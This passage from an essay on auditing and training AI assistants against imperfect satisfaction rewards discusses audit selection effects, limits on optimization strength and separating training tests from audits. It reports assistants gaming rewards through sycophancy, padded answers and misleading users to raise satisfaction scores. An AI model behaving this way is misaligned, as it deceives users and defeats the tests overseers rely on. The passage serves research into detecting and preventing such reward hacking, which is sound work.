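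Auditing does not fully remove the pressure to pass. If a developer discards each version that fails and keeps trying, the audit itself selects for versions that pass. Suppose every version is harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested, and change the facts and the participants for each test.

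Developers can also limit how hard they train on any imperfect reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of training as the number of answers from which the highest-scoring one is chosen. As that number grows, the chosen answer is increasingly an extreme one, which may score highly because of a flaw in the reward. After their twelfth version failed, Nie and colleagues decided that their reward model should score a new version above the previous one no more than 65% of the time. The next three versions increased engagement again. That limit might not suit a reward for authentic satisfaction, but a sudden, very large improvement should make a developer suspicious.

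The method of training matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that a reward that combined 26 signals worked reasonably well for choosing the best of several answers. When they used the same reward for reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 116 to 253 words without saying much more, and simulated users became more likely to disengage.

### The case for training on it anyway

Keeping the test out of training has a drawback, because developers have to train assistants on something. If they use thumbs-up ratings, they will be rewarding satisfaction that nobody has checked. Even a disclosure that misses a quarter of every false gain would reduce the reward for misleading the two users from 12 points each to 3. Training on the test with that disclosure would still slightly favour misleading them, but a more thorough disclosure could remove the incentive.

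An audit can also reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. Williams and colleagues tried to correct a bad reward with safety examples and filters, but often failed. Changing the reward may work better. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on simulated hindsight feedback, and far fewer customers had regrets than with assistants trained on immediate ratings, even though the simulated hindsight was incomplete.

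Zhu and colleagues provide some further support for the idea that an imperfect reward can still improve on a cruder one. Their reward combined signs of progress, such as insight and commitment to change, with whether users came back. In simulations it avoided the fall in disclosure that came from rewarding agreement alone. They then trained a version of Ash by a gentler method than reinforcement learning and gave it to about 6,700 people for three weeks. These users were 2.6 percentage points more likely to return after a week than users of the existing version, and they expressed more insight and positive feeling. However, returning to a chatbot doesn't show that a person's life is better, and the trial did not include a disclosure test.

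A sensible compromise is to train on a cheap version of the test and keep a thorough version for auditing. The training version could use simulated users, a judge model and a limited set of facts. The audit would use real people, facts gathered by an outsider, and the standards participants stated before first using the assistant. The audit results should never go back into training. If scores rose on the training version but stayed the same on the audit, the developer would know that the assistant was learning to pass the test rather than to help.

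Han and colleagues suggest a way to make the training version harder to exploit. Their experiment added the scores for hearts and helpfulness, so a large gain in hearts could compensate for a loss of helpfulness. They propose counting hearts only when an answer is helpful enough. A developer could similarly count a gain in satisfaction only for users whose informed ratings and earlier standards support it. The two misled users would then contribute nothing to the reward, provided that the training version of the test recognised that they had been misled.
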